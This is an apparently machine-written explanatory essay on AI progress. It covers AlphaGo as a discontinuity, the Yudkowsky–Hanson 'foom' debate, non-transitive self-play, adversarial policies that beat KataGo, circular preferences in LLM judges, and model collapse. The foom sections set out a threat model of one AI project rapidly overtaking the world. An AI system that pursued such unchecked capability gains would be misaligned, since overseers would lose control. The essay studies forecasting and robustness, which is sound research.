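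No single step reaches ten years, AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity, but the four add up to just over 14. Whether Go had a discontinuity by that standard depends on whether we count AlphaGo as one advance or four. One team made all four in two years, which is a reason to count them as one. But the ratings also fit a change in the rate of progress, since they rose by about 1,000 points a year from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, five times as fast as before.

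### How firm is the estimate?

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar calculation in a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He first measured progress in stones and concluded that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky objected that Elo was the obvious measure, and that someone looking back could have chosen stones because they made the past look predictable. Christiano replied that by a stone he meant 230 Elo points, but he redid the calculation in Elo. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for faster hardware during play, and some more for inflated ratings, which left seven to nine. He later settled on "probably 10".

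Christiano's figure of 11 years is lower than the table's 14 mainly because he starts from an earlier date. He treats Crazy Stone's level as the level of 2012, so AlphaGo has to make up for three slow years before it counts as ahead of the trend. The table starts in 2015 and doesn't subtract those years.

Measured by human ranks, programs beat the best players almost when the trend predicted. The usual conversion treats a 9-dan professional as equal to an amateur 9 dan, which puts the programs of 2012 four or five stones below that level. Gaining nearly a stone a year, they would have caught up in 2016 or 2017. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and expected superhuman play in 2015, only a year too early. Other expectations were more pessimistic than the trend. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a win over a professional was at least a decade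 away, and Yudkowsky took this at the time to mean that AlphaGo was a decade ahead of the trend. The table does put AlphaGo Lee almost nine years ahead, because by its Elo ratings the program was eight stones stronger than Crazy Stone, not four or five. The other six years or so came after programs had drawn level with the best humans.

Ratings above those of the best humans are the hardest to check. *Truth From Zero* (2017), a blog post on the AlphaGo programs, puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, which implies a lead of nearly 1,200 for AlphaGo Master. Master's 60 straight wins confirm only that its lead was at least about 500 points, because a player with that lead would win 60 in a row about one time in twenty. The rest of the estimate depends on games between programs, mostly DeepMind's own. Christiano thinks ratings from such games systematically exaggerate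 differences at the top.

Hardware used during play explains less of the gain in strength than we might expect. The distributed version of AlphaGo Fan had 22 times as many graphics processors as the single-machine version and won 77% of games against it, a lead of about 210 Elo points, or one year of progress. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) reaches the same conclusion from DeepMind's tests, in which exponential growth in hardware produced at most roughly linear growth in Elo. AlphaGo Zero also played on far fewer chips than AlphaGo Lee.

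AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three-day training run. At about 200 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, that adds up to some 12 years of playing time. Unless each machine played many games at once, DeepMind needed well over a thousand machines to finish in three days.

The earlier trend came from people with far fewer resources. One or two people wrote Zen, Crazy Stone and most of their rivals, and university groups built the rest. AlphaGo's first paper has twenty authors. Facebook and the Japanese company Dwango also began to support Go programs at around this time, so part of the break was probably a sudden increase in spending, which had been very low. We can't say how large a part, because nobody kept a record of playing strength per dollar. But spending can't explain the whole break, because in DeepMind's tests AlphaGo Zero's newer, combined network added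 as much playing strength as about six years of progress at the old rate.

### The same algorithm in chess

Chess had a much longer history of serious investment, and its progress was smoother. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. Between 1984 and 2018, the best rating never jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years. Around that time, the association moved some programs to a faster computer and added a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, so better software accounts for only part of the jump.

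AlphaZero is missing from this record because it ran on Google's own chips and DeepMind never released it. But we can estimate its gain from its match against Stockfish, which it won with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That is a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007, so AlphaZero's lead equaled about two years of progress at that rate.

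Even AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish may owe a lot to hardware. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times Stockfish's processing power. If each doubling were worth 20 points to Stockfish, matching that power would have added about 240 points, more than AlphaZero's lead. The commenter was guessing at both numbers, and the comparison treats very different kinds of chip as interchangeable. Still, nearly the same method put Go programs a decade ahead and chess programs perhaps two years ahead. The chess figure may be somewhat low because strong chess programs draw most of their games, which keeps their ratings close together.

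AI Impacts has also considered whether AlphaZero is a reason to expect sudden progress in AI generally. It had heard that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with one system. AI Impacts wrote that it had not investigated this claim, and asked whether anyone had put much effort into that ability before. It would expect more discontinuities if recent AI had produced at least one large one on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. Playing strength in Go is arguably such a measure, although few people were trying to improve it.

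### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and the economist Hanson had been debating "foom" since 2008. Foom means a fast, local takeoff, in which a single AI project improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world combined. Hanson thought this was unlikely because, in his view, broad ability depends on a large stock of knowledge and many specialised tools, which many firms develop and share, so no one project can get far ahead.

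Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero looked nothing like this. It discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. Its design was simpler than its predecessors', and it came from one laboratory. He also stressed that in two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them, without any program needing to redesign itself. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. But he said he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress, since events had been more extreme than his own position.

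The Go record partly supports this, since one laboratory did pull far ahead, and Christiano grants it a lead of about five years over its nearest competitor. But "never coming close" is too strong for programs that could beat professionals with a four-stone handicap. Discarding human knowledge also had little to do with the speed. AlphaGo Master, which had learned from human games, already had 90% of AlphaGo Zero's lead over Crazy Stone. AlphaGo Zero showed that human games were unnecessary, an important result, but most of the rapid progress had happened while DeepMind was still using them.

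Hanson had already answered a similar argument about the first AlphaGo in *How Different AGI Software*. He wrote that individual products often improve in large jumps, and that a small team working in secret can sometimes greatly improve one. Whole economies grow more steadily because they combine many products. A Go program has a narrow range of uses, like a typical product, while a human-level general AI would need a range more like that of an economy. Before changing his mind, he wanted to see a dataset of software projects in which some class of AI programs showed unusually large gains over an unusually wide range of uses.

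In his 2017 reply about AlphaGo Zero, Hanson also argued that computer science has long had simple, general tools that outperform people at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool. Software that does many things still tends to combine tools in complicated ways, and he saw no reason for one more tool to change that.

No result in Go could show how complex a general system has to be, but Hanson's reply overlooks how much simpler AlphaGo itself became. Earlier versions combined separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions, hand-designed features, and quick simulated games. DeepMind replaced all this with one network and a simpler search, and the program got stronger. One case proves little, and a commenter suggested that a long series of systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would be much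 better evidence. Large language models have since provided a good deal of that evidence. Hanson also estimated at the time that human-level AI might be centuries away at past rates of progress, which now looks far too long.

Yudkowsky later said that events had gone even further in his direction, because simple designs had generalised widely when developers gave them more computing power. But he also concluded that if AI can become very capable without improving itself, it might spend some time at or somewhat above human level before any foom begins, which weakens his original picture.

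### Christiano's case for continuity

Christiano argued in 2018 that people usually build a somewhat worse version of a technology before they build a very good one, so even very rapid progress should come with some warning. The best counterexample he could think of was nuclear weapons. The Go record partly fits his argument, because each new version of AlphaGo came less than a year after a weaker one. But the same laboratory built those weaker versions, and a competitor relying on the public trend would have had little time to respond.

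In a late 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano put the view more precisely. He said a giant jump would surprise him if many people had been working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, and that many people generally work on a problem if it is worth a lot of money. On this account, Go programs could jump because so few people had tried hard to improve them, while chess programs had much less room to jump. The estimates of 14 years and two years fit that explanation well, though two games are a small sample and Christiano already knew how both had turned out.

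Yudkowsky answered that the work leading to transformative AI might also happen in a neglected area. He cited EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from much less experience than earlier programs, perhaps a quarter as much. Christiano said that a fourfold gain was unremarkable in a small field where there had recently been twofold and fourfold gains. But he agreed that his view depends on transformative AI coming from a crowded, well-funded field. He said that a major commercial application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view.

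Christiano also accepted that the AlphaGo programs had moved faster than his first estimate implied, and that ten years ahead "is just a lot bigger than 5". He still thinks jumps on this scale are rare and get rarer as a technology becomes more important. But if AI systems came to improve AI the way AlphaZero improved at games, he said, "it would happen extremely fast".

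## What happens when strategies beat each other in a circle?

In Go and chess, a program that beats its predecessor usually beats the versions before that too. Self-play leads to steady progress only if this is roughly true, and Elo ratings also depend on it. In a non-transitive game, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. A program can then win every match against its previous version without improving overall.

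### Three rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against its latest version, and the first version always plays rock. The second version learns to play paper, the third learns scissors, and the fourth learns rock. Each new version beats the previous one every time, but after three rounds of training the program is back to always playing rock.

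In a cycle of three strategies, the fourth version plays identically to the first, so the two would split their games evenly. Adding up the results between successive versions would still make the cycle look like rapid progress. If each version plays a little randomly and so wins 91% of its games against the last, the Elo formula converts that to a lead of 400 points, and three such leads put the fourth version 1,200 points above the first.

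DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post about a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, calls this problem forgetting and describes the program as "chasing its tail". In StarCraft, unlike rock-paper-scissors, players can also improve in ways that help against every opponent, such as controlling units more precisely. A program can therefore get better at these skills while still cycling through strategies that beat each other.

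### The disc game

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, worked out how to separate the two. They describe a game by a function φ(v, w), which is positive if player v tends to beat player w, negative if v tends to lose, and zero if they are evenly matched. Swapping the players flips the sign. A player can be a neural network, with v as its parameters.

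Their simplest example of pure cycling is the disc game. Each player is a point in a disc centred on (0, 0), and the result is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

Suppose three players are spaced evenly around the edge of the disc, at a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87). When a meets b, the result is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, so a wins. By the same calculation, b beats c and c beats a, each by 0.87. The disc game therefore contains rock-paper-scissors and infinitely many other cycles.

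The formula equals the two players' distances from the centre multiplied together, times the sine of the angle from v anticlockwise to w. Each player therefore beats everyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone on the other side. The best reply to any opponent is the point on the edge a quarter turn clockwise from it, so a program that always learns the best reply to its latest version returns to its starting point after four rounds. Players further from the centre win and lose by more, and the player at the centre draws with everyone.

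Balduzzi and colleagues call a game purely cyclic if every player's wins and losses average out to zero across all opponents, as they do in the disc game. In a purely transitive game, each player has a rating f, and the result of a match between v and w is the difference between their ratings, φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). They proved that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of one transitive game and one cyclic game. Each player's rating in the transitive part is its average result against all players, and the cyclic part is what remains after subtracting the rating differences from the results.

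For example, suppose the odds between each pair of three programs are expressed as Elo leads. A leads B by 250 points, B leads C by 250, and C leads A by 100. If we count each program as drawing against itself, a lead of 0, then A's average lead is (0 + 250 − 100)/3 = 50. B's average is 0 and C's is −50.

| Match | Actual lead | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 250 | 50 | 200 |
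| B over C | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| C over A | 100 | −100 | 200 |

These ratings predict that A will win 64% of its games against C, but A loses 64% of them. No other ratings could get all three matches right, because any ratings that put A above B and B above C also put A above C.

Average results also depend on who else is in the pool. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies have an average score of zero. If we add a second copy of scissors, rock beats two of its three opponents and comes first, while paper comes last, even though no strategy has improved. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore compare whole populations. They look for a Nash equilibrium, here a mixture of players that no single player beats on average, such as a third each of rock, paper and scissors. To compare two populations, they let each side choose the best mixture of its own players and calculate the expected result.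 Adding duplicates doesn't change this result.

This theory covers only games in which both players have the same role, so it doesn't directly apply to language-model loops in which a proposer sets problems for a solver.

### Spinning tops

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that how much strategies in a real game beat each other in circles depends on the level of play. They pictured all of a game's strategies stacked by overall strength, with each layer wider the more its strategies beat each other in circles. They expected the stack to look like a spinning top, with a point at the bottom, a wide middle, and a narrow stem at the top where the best strategies are.

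Enormous circles provably exist somewhere in the stack. Two players can use their early moves as a code to tell each other who they are. Each then looks up in an agreed table whether it is supposed to win this match, and plays accordingly. If the players can exchange n bits of information before the result is settled, then 2ⁿ strategies can produce any pattern of results, including one giant circle. In Go, each player can fill half the board in any order, which conveys about 1,000 bits, and can still lose on purpose by resigning. Go therefore contains a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In tic-tac-toe, the same argument gives a circle of 47 strategies.

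No sensible person would play this way, which helps explain why the circles should shrink near the top. A strong player can't waste its opening moves on signals or lose games on purpose. The researchers checked this in tic-tac-toe by repeating the calculation for players that look further and further ahead, and the guaranteed length of the circle fell rapidly. Differences in style also matter less among strong players. A chess opening may work well against one reply and badly against another, but this decides fewer games once both players know how to handle either. The stack narrows at the bottom because few strategies lose to almost everyone.

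To test the shape, the researchers used eight small board games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and Go and Hex on tiny boards. For each game, they created about 1,000 players by varying a search program's random choices and how far ahead it looked, and they included players that tried to lose. They put the players in the Nash equilibrium into a top group, then formed the next group the same way from the remaining players, and so on. A large group means that many players at that level are needed to cover each other's weaknesses. The groups were largest at intermediate strength in all eight games, and also among the 900 players DeepMind produced while training its StarCraft program.

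This is good evidence for small board games but weaker evidence for large ones, because the boards were mostly 3×3 or 4×4. None of the board-game players had trained to exploit a particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues also warn that the StarCraft data reflect DeepMind's training method more than the game itself. Every later player there had trained to beat the earliest ones, so the earliest look as if they were trying to lose.

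Some games don't have this shape. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever has more troops on a battlefield wins it. The groups of strategies that beat each other in a circle kept growing as the strategies got stronger, because the best way to play is to choose unpredictably among all orderings of the battlefields. Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, gave a similar result. In both games, players act without knowing something important about their opponent. This suggests that hidden information can keep these groups large even among strong players, though two small games aren't enough to establish it.

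The shape affects how many opponents a program needs in training. If the training population contains every member of one group, any new player that beats them all must belong to a stronger group. To test the effect of population size, the researchers started with the k weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. Small populations went in circles in every game except one with purely Elo-based results, where a single opponent was enough. Larger populations got further before they stalled. Above a critical size, training reached the strongest player in almost every experiment, although in the disc game no population was large enough.

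This is a real threshold, because near the critical size, keeping only a few more opponents could turn a run that stalls into one that reaches the top. But the jump would appear between separate runs, not within a single run. The procedure also picked its players from a ready-made list, so we don't know how sharp the threshold is when a neural network has to learn each new strategy.

A program that starts with strong play, from search or human games, begins in the narrower part of the top and needs fewer opponents. That may be why AlphaZero, which searches before each move, succeeded by playing only against its latest version. This isn't a reliable rule, though, because the Generals.io program described earlier also trained only against its current version, in a game with hidden information, and still beat the best human players.

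### Training against past opponents

The oldest remedy, called fictitious self-play, is to keep earlier versions and train against all of them equally. In rock-paper-scissors, the program again starts with rock and learns paper. The best reply to an even mixture of rock and paper is still paper, which beats one and draws with the other, so the program plays paper for another round. Scissors does equally well only once paper makes up two thirds of the history. The program still rotates through the three moves, but it stays with each one for longer and longer, and their shares in the history approach a third each, which is the Nash equilibrium. The latest version on its own remains as easy to beat as before.

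*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that giving every past opponent an equal chance of being chosen wastes many games on opponents far too weak to teach the program anything. It describes a prioritised version that chooses each past opponent with a probability based on x, the program's win rate against it. One option makes the probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours the hardest opponents. Suppose the program wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three past versions. With p = 2, it plays them in 1%, 28% and 71% of its training games. Another option uses x(1 − x), which favours evenly matched opponents and gives 18%, 50% and 32%.

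Policy-space response oracles, the method introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), choose the mixture by calculation:

1. Start with one player that moves at random.
2. Play everyone in the population against everyone else and record the results in a table.
3. Find the Nash equilibrium of that table.
4. Train a new player to beat that mixture, add it to the population, and go back to step 2.

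The "oracle" is whatever training method produces the new player in step 4. Ordinary self-play is the special case where the mixture contains only the latest player. If we start with rock in rock-paper-scissors, the method adds paper. Since paper beats rock, the equilibrium is now all paper, so the method adds scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Nothing can beat that mixture, so training stops. The main drawback is the size of the table, which grows with the square of the population in a two-player game.

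The method can stop too early. In the disc game, any three players that beat each other in a circle can be mixed to match the unbeatable player at the centre, so the method stops even if all three are near the centre and win only by small margins. Players further out would beat a predictable opponent by much larger margins. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore train each player in the equilibrium only against those it already beats or draws with, so that it builds on its strengths. Training each player on its weaknesses instead would move the players in the disc game towards the centre and make them more alike.

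They compared these methods on Colonel Blotto and a related game called Lotto, giving each the same number of training steps. Building on strengths worked best, training against the Nash mixture and training against all past players came next and did about equally well, and ordinary self-play came last. However, this ranking counted only the final player from self-play. When the researchers kept all the players self-play had produced, that group slightly outperformed the two middle methods in Blotto, which suggests that much of the benefit in that game comes from keeping old players.

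### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play wasn't enough to produce strong players in StarCraft II, where two players build armies on a partly hidden map. Some strategies are harder to learn than others, and a program that abandons them early never finds out how good they could have been. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating human games, which put it above 84% of human players, and then trained in a league with three kinds of player. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how the league worked:

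- Main agents try to beat everyone. They train against their own latest versions and against past players from the whole league, with the most difficult opponents coming up most often.
- Main exploiters play only against the current main agents. They don't need to be good at StarCraft in general, only to find something that the main agents can't handle.
- League exploiters play against past players from the whole league and look for weaknesses that they all share.

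The league regularly resets the exploiters to the version that had only imitated humans, so that they look for new weaknesses instead of just refining attacks on old ones. It also periodically stores a frozen copy of each player as a future opponent. Twelve players trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 copies. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players.

To see how much each part contributed, the researchers ran shorter experiments on a single map. In a league with only main agents, the main agent's Elo rating was 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The exploiters had a much larger effect on how hard the whole league was to exploit. The three leagues scored 6%, 35% and 62% on the population measure described above.

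They also compared ways of choosing opponents for the main agents. The last column of the table gives the program's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Worst win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
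| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Ordinary self-play learned fast and came within 21 rating points of the best method, which would win about 53% of games between them. But at a typical point in training, some earlier version of the self-play program could beat it more than half the time, which the ratings alone didn't show. Training only against past versions avoided this problem but was much slower, so AlphaStar combined the two.

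In the full league, the Nash equilibrium put most of its weight on recent players, so newer strategies replaced older ones. Vinyals and colleagues take this as evidence that the league wasn't cycling through the same strategies. They also found that the main exploiters got weaker over time, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit.

### Beating the latest opponent

A program's win rate against its latest opponent can therefore jump without any general improvement. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two can differ in Core War, a 1984 game in which two short programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. A language model repeatedly edits a program, and the system keeps the edits that do best in battle. This loop changes only the game programs, not the language model.

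In the first experiment, the researchers evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. Ninety-six percent of the human programs lost to or drew with at least one evolved program, but the average evolved program beat or drew with only 28% of them. This was still an improvement, since programs that the language model wrote in a single attempt beat fewer than 2%. But it was far smaller than one would expect from the evolved programs' win rate against the opponents they were trained on.

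In the second experiment, each new program had to beat the winners of earlier rounds. When the researchers increased the number of past winners from one to ten, the number of three-way circles fell by 77%. But even when the programs trained only against the latest winner, their average success against unfamiliar human-written programs rose over the rounds. Circles therefore don't prove that a loop has stalled, and we need to test it against opponents from outside the loop to find out.

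### A superhuman program with a large weakness

A high rating can also hide a serious weakness. KataGo is a Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72%.

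However, the adversary loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to make a particular kind of blunder and is otherwise bad at Go. This is a circle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs who play ordinary Go, and those amateurs beat the adversary. Human experts can also learn the adversary's trick and use it to beat KataGo consistently without a computer's help. By the Elo formula, a 97% win rate would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo, which makes no sense for a program that amateurs can beat. KataGo's rating was accurate for the opponents it normally met, but none of them looked for this weakness.

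The result fits poorly with the spinning-top picture. Czarnecki and colleagues expected comparisons involving very strong Go players to be mostly transitive, and Wang and colleagues point out that theirs was not. The two findings may be compatible if strong players who are all trying to play well rarely beat each other in circles, but a weak player trained to beat one strong program can still do so. The spinning-top experiments used general search programs, so they couldn't have revealed such a specialist.

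Even a single known weakness can be hard to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained adversaries defeated all of them. KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training, and it then never lost to the original adversary. But a new adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, and another won 56% against the May 2024 version even when KataGo used a very large amount of search.

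For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo and training adversaries for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary when it used a moderate amount of search. It could still beat the earlier adversaries, so it wasn't cycling between strategies. But these repeated jumps in win rate overstated how robust KataGo had become. The final adversary still won 42% of its games when KataGo used heavy search. A separately trained adversary won 81% against moderate search, with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended KataGo.

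The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, but this version was vulnerable too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play itself is a likely cause, because a program that only meets opponents that play as it does is rarely pushed to explore unusual positions. They inferred this from ruling out the network type and did not test it directly. It does fit the AlphaStar results, where opponents trained only to find weaknesses made the whole league much harder to exploit.

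### Circles in rankings

The same problem occurs when people rank many programs at once. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained neural networks to play Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck, and ran a tournament among 50 of them, with 500 games per pair. Among the top 20, 15% of trios beat each other in a circle. We'd expect 25% if every match were a coin toss, and none with a perfect ranking. In 26 of the 190 pairs among these 20, the lower-rated player was clearly better than the higher-rated one. Luck alone should produce at most about five such pairs.

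The player that won the largest share of its games ranked only eighth by number of opponents beaten, because it won heavily against weak opponents but lost to 11 of its 49 rivals. A player's rank within the group also barely predicted how it would do against two language models that played the same game (the correlation was −0.12). The players that did best against the language models had trained for much of the time against a fixed set of outside opponents, and they finished near the bottom of the top 20 within the group. Ananda Kumar used only one random seed for each training method, so the differences between methods may be partly luck, but the tournament still shows that a program's rank within its own family can be a poor guide to its strength against other opponents.

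Language models can also create circles when they act as judges. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval ask a strong model which of two answers is better, and often compare every model with the same baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges sometimes prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that model rankings therefore depend on the baseline. The three programs in the table above show how the baseline can change a ranking. Against B, A wins 81% of games and C wins 19%, so A ranks well above C. Against C, B wins 81% and A wins 36%, so B ranks well above A, even though A usually beats B.

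An important cause is that judges favour an answer because of its position in the pair. Showing stronger judges each pair in both orders reduced the circles more than choosing the order at random. Changing the instructions seems to help much less. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even GPT-4 had significantly circular preferences, and earlier researchers had tried six prompts with limited success. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends comparing every model with every other and fitting one score per model to all the results. The resulting rankings don't depend on a baseline and agree better with human rankings, but one score per model still can't represent a circle.

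A judge like this can also serve as the verifier in a self-generated training loop. The loop could then go in circles even on a task with a clear best answer. For example, the judge might prefer detailed answers to short ones, cautious answers to detailed ones, and short answers to cautious ones. A model that started with short answers and always trained towards the judge's latest preference would be writing short answers again after three rounds, even though each new version had beaten the one before.

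## When does training on a model's own output make it worse?

In the simplest loops, each model trains on the previous model's output, with no judge to choose between outputs. These loops can end in model collapse, depending mainly on whether the original data stays in the training set and whether new data from the world keeps arriving.

### Fitting a bell curve to its own samples

The simplest case replaces the language model with a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, which has two parameters, a mean (the centre) and a variance (the average squared distance from the centre). Suppose we measure the heights of M people and fit a bell curve to them. We then draw M artificial heights from that curve, fit a new curve to those alone, and repeat.

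The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the data most probable. Its mean is the sample's average, and its variance is the average squared distance from that average. This variance comes out slightly too low, because the heights lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. Measured from the true mean, the squared distances would average the true variance, σ². But σ²/M of that, on average, is the squared error of the sample's mean, and only the rest goes into the fitted variance. The expected variance after one round is therefore σ²(1 − 1/M), a bias that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, also derive. After t rounds it is

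σ²(1 − 1/M)^t

With M = 100, each round removes 1% of the variance, and after 100 rounds 0.99^100, or about 37%, is left.

As the variance shrinks, the mean drifts from its true value. Each round shifts the mean by a random amount whose expected square exactly equals the variance lost in that round. After 100 rounds, the mean is typically about 0.8 standard deviations from its true value, where the standard deviation is the square root of the original variance.

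The 37% is an average over many repetitions of the whole experiment. The median is about 13%, because a few repetitions in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up. For the same reason, correcting the bias doesn't stop the variance from shrinking. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M keeps the expected variance at σ² forever, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still shrinks to zero with certainty. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a rise and a fall of the same percentage leave it smaller than before. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original.

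The variance shrinks more slowly when M is larger. With a million heights per round, losing the same share of it would take a million rounds. For a model trained on a huge dataset, sampling error alone should therefore do little harm in a few rounds, at least to common cases.

### Why rare cases go first

A sample can miss rare cases completely. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing something that occurs once in 1,000 times, but almost no chance of missing something that occurs once in 100 times. If the next model copies the frequencies in its data, it gives a missing case a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. The shares of common cases also drift up and down until, after enough rounds, only one case remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that the chance of a particular case being the one that remains equals its original share, so a case that started at one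 in 1,000 eventually disappears in 99.9% of runs.

When a bell curve of heights narrows, extreme heights become much rarer, though their probability never reaches zero. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, the share of samples within one original standard deviation of the mean rises from 68% to 90%. The share more than three original standard deviations away falls from one in 370 to less than one in a million.

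Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late collapse, the model's output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less. Besides finite samples, they name two causes that more data would not eliminate. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, or training may fail to find the best fit even when one exists.

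### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between for each next token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

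The researchers then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on this dataset and repeated the process for nine generations, in five separate runs. When they kept none of the original text, the models' perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points, to roughly 54 to 62. When they mixed a random 10% of the original text into every round, it worsened only slightly.

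One prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers. The first model continued it with somewhat muddled sentences about churches. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the output narrowed towards text to which the first model assigned a high probability, as the theory predicts. But the later models also made new errors, writing some text that the first model would almost never have produced.

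These results are a severe test in one respect, because the models wrote their text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling in proportion to the model's probabilities. Rare continuations therefore disappear partly because of how the text is generated. The bell curve shows how much this can matter. If the standard deviation of each round's samples is 10% smaller than that of the curve they come from, the variance falls by 19% a round regardless of sample size, and only 12% is left after ten rounds.

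The damage was limited in another respect. Even when trained without any original text, the later models predicted Wikipedia articles far better than OPT-125m did before training on such articles, when its perplexity was 115.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In the more damaging version of that experiment, each new dataset replaced the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that data more often accumulates. For example, the training sets for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion over three versions, presumably with both human and synthetic text being added. The researchers compared the two cases in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The true values also contain random noise with variance σ². Every round uses the same T examples, but with new, noisy answers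 from the latest model.

Earlier work had shown that if each round's answers replace the last, the expected test error after n rounds is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if the answers accumulate, it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

To see where the squares come from, let e₁ be the error in the first model's weights, caused by noise in the real answers. The second model trains on two batches of equal size. The real batch alone would give it an error of e₁. The synthetic batch alone would give e₁ + e₂, because it contains the first model's error plus fresh noise. Training on both gives the average, e₁ + e₂/2. The third model averages e₁, e₁ + e₂ and e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃, which comes to e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3. The noise from round i has weight 1/i because its batch is one of i in the pool. Test error depends on the squares of these weights, and their sum stays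 below π²/6, or about 1.64, for any number of rounds. If each new batch replaces the earlier data instead, every round's noise keeps its full weight, so n rounds give n times the test error of one round.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained why it helps. To check this, the researchers considered a training set that grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. With that set, error grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, slowly but without limit. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's.

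| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

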